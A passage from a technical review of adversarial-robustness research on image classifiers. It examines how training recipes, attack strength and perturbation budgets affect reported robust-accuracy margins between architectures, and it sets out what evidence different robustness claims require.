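Changing only the weight decay added 5.8 points to accuracy under AutoAttack and almost nothing to clean accuracy, so a team that checked only clean accuracy would not notice a poor setting. Networks with low weight decay overfit sooner, but that does not explain the whole effect. When Pang and colleagues cut the learning rate earlier, before overfitting began, the highest of the three weight decay values still gave the best robust accuracy.

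Other training settings also affect robust accuracy. Training ResNet-18 with AdamW instead of the usual optimiser, stochastic gradient descent with momentum, lowered its accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.5% to 42.4%. Increasing the batch size for WRN-34-10 from 128 to 512 lowered its accuracy under PGD-10 from 56.6% to 50.2%, but raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size recovered most of the loss.

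These effects are as large as the margins between architectures. In the comparison that introduced AdvRush, ResNet-18 had 43.2% accuracy under AutoAttack and DenseNet-121 had 47.5%. With the recipe of Pang and colleagues, the same two designs reached 48.5% and 51.6%. DenseNet-121 then exceeded the published figures for RobNet-free (48.6%) and AdvRush (50.1%). The searched networks might gain just as much from the better recipe, but testing this would take a new comparison.

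A similar objection applies to the RobustResNet results. Huang, Lu and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0002 for their main comparison. When Pang and colleagues trained WRN-34-10 with TRADES, raising weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 added 2.3 to 2.9 points under AutoAttack. That gain is about as large as RobustResNet-A1's lead over WRN-28-10, although A1 might also benefit from the higher weight decay.

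Training both networks with the same recipe does not fully solve the problem, because a setting can suit one network better. In one set of TRADES experiments, WRN-34-20 trailed the narrower WRN-34-10 by 0.95 points with a weight decay of 0.0002 and led it by 0.6 points with a weight decay of 0.0005. Pang and colleagues give no standard deviations for these results, and both differences are small enough to be due to chance, while the 6.5-point swing between the two RobNet experiments is too large to be.

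### Whether the attack treats both networks alike

A margin can also appear because the attack works better on one network than on the other. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, attribute many unreliable robustness tests to mismatched models, unverified attack implementations and unequal computing budgets. Their benchmark, AttackBench, compares implementations under the same conditions so that researchers can choose an effective one.

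After training with the one-step method in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, WRN-28-10 had 51.3% accuracy under PGD-50 but 42.4% under AutoAttack, a drop of 8.9 points. When Huang, Lu and colleagues trained the same architecture with TRADES, its accuracy dropped by only 4.2 points between PGD-20 and AutoAttack. Two networks that tie under PGD could therefore be almost five points apart under AutoAttack.

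Some methods use fewer attack steps early in training and add more later. Pang and colleagues found that with one such schedule, ResNet-18's robust accuracy fell by only 0.4 points under PGD-10 but by 2.5 under AutoAttack.

In a broad comparison of image classifiers, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) measured robustness with FGSM and PGD and then with AutoAttack. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.64, and the order of the models changed substantially. Average accuracy fell from about 20% to 4% with AutoAttack, so the differences between most models were small. A weak attack can therefore rank models that have almost no robustness to a strong one, as happened with FGSM and NERO-Net.

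### Four claims and the evidence they need

"Five points more robust" can describe two trained networks, two architectures, a search method or the safety of a whole system.

The claim that one trained network beat another needs the least evidence. Both networks should face the same strong attack, with the same budget, on all the test images, and the margin should exceed the sampling error. One training run is enough, because the claim is only about those weights. The retest by Huang, Lu and colleagues meets this standard for RobNet-large-v2 and WRN-28-10.

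To show that an architecture is better under any good recipe, researchers would have to tune the recipe separately for each network, using the same amount of computation for each. They could try several weight decays and losses, choose the settings and stopping point on held-out images, and then train each network several times with its best recipe. Repeating the comparison with extra or generated images would show whether the lead persists under stronger training. No set of experiments can cover every recipe, but it is good evidence if the same architecture stays ahead under several well-tuned ones.

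RobustResNet-A1 comes closest, since it leads WRN-28-10 with three losses and two longer training recipes. But its lead shrinks as training improves, and the weight decay in the main comparison may have lowered the baseline's accuracy. Exactly matched models are scarce even for measuring the effect of training. Of the 186 robust models Bunzel examined, only 90 have a counterpart with the same architecture and standard training.

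A claim about a search method needs evidence from repeated searches, because one search is a single observation, no matter how many images researchers use to test the network it finds. If five searches produce networks whose robust accuracies have a standard deviation of one point, their average is still uncertain by about ±1.2 points. Researchers also need to compare these networks with random ones from the same search space, chosen with the same total computation, and to make this comparison in more than one search space.

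Wu and colleagues provide part of this evidence by running each search algorithm 100 times on NAS-Bench-201. Gambella and colleagues describe their dataset as a common evaluation framework for future work. But all its networks are small and share one training recipe, so a method that does well there still needs to be tested on larger networks.

Showing that a system is safer requires a different kind of evidence. RobNet-free's original gain was from 47.5% to 52.6% accuracy under PGD-100, which removes about one error in ten and leaves 47.4% of the attacked images misclassified. If an attacker who knows the network can try five unrelated images and needs only one to succeed, the chance of success falls from 97.6% to 96.0%.

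Those figures also apply to only one budget. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) tests at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255, and notes that many studies use only one budget, typically 8/255. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, networks trained with the same method for budgets of 2, 4 and 8/255 had 76.1%, 62.1% and 42.4% accuracy under AutoAttack at those budgets. Between 4 and 8/255, accuracy fell by about five points for each additional 1/255, so an attacker with a slightly larger budget could cancel a five-point gain. The ranking of training methods also changed with the budget. Plain FGSM training came second of four at 2 and 4/255 but left the network with 0% accuracy at 8/255.

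An attacker may also choose a different kind of change. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten leading CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench and reported an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 points, which appears to be the accuracy lost when the attack can use whichever norm works best. This gap is several times the margin between most of the architectures in the first table.

To judge a system's safety, its developers would need to know who can alter its inputs, by how much and how often, and what happens after a wrong answer. They would then have to attack the complete system, including any checks that could catch the classifier's mistakes, under those conditions.
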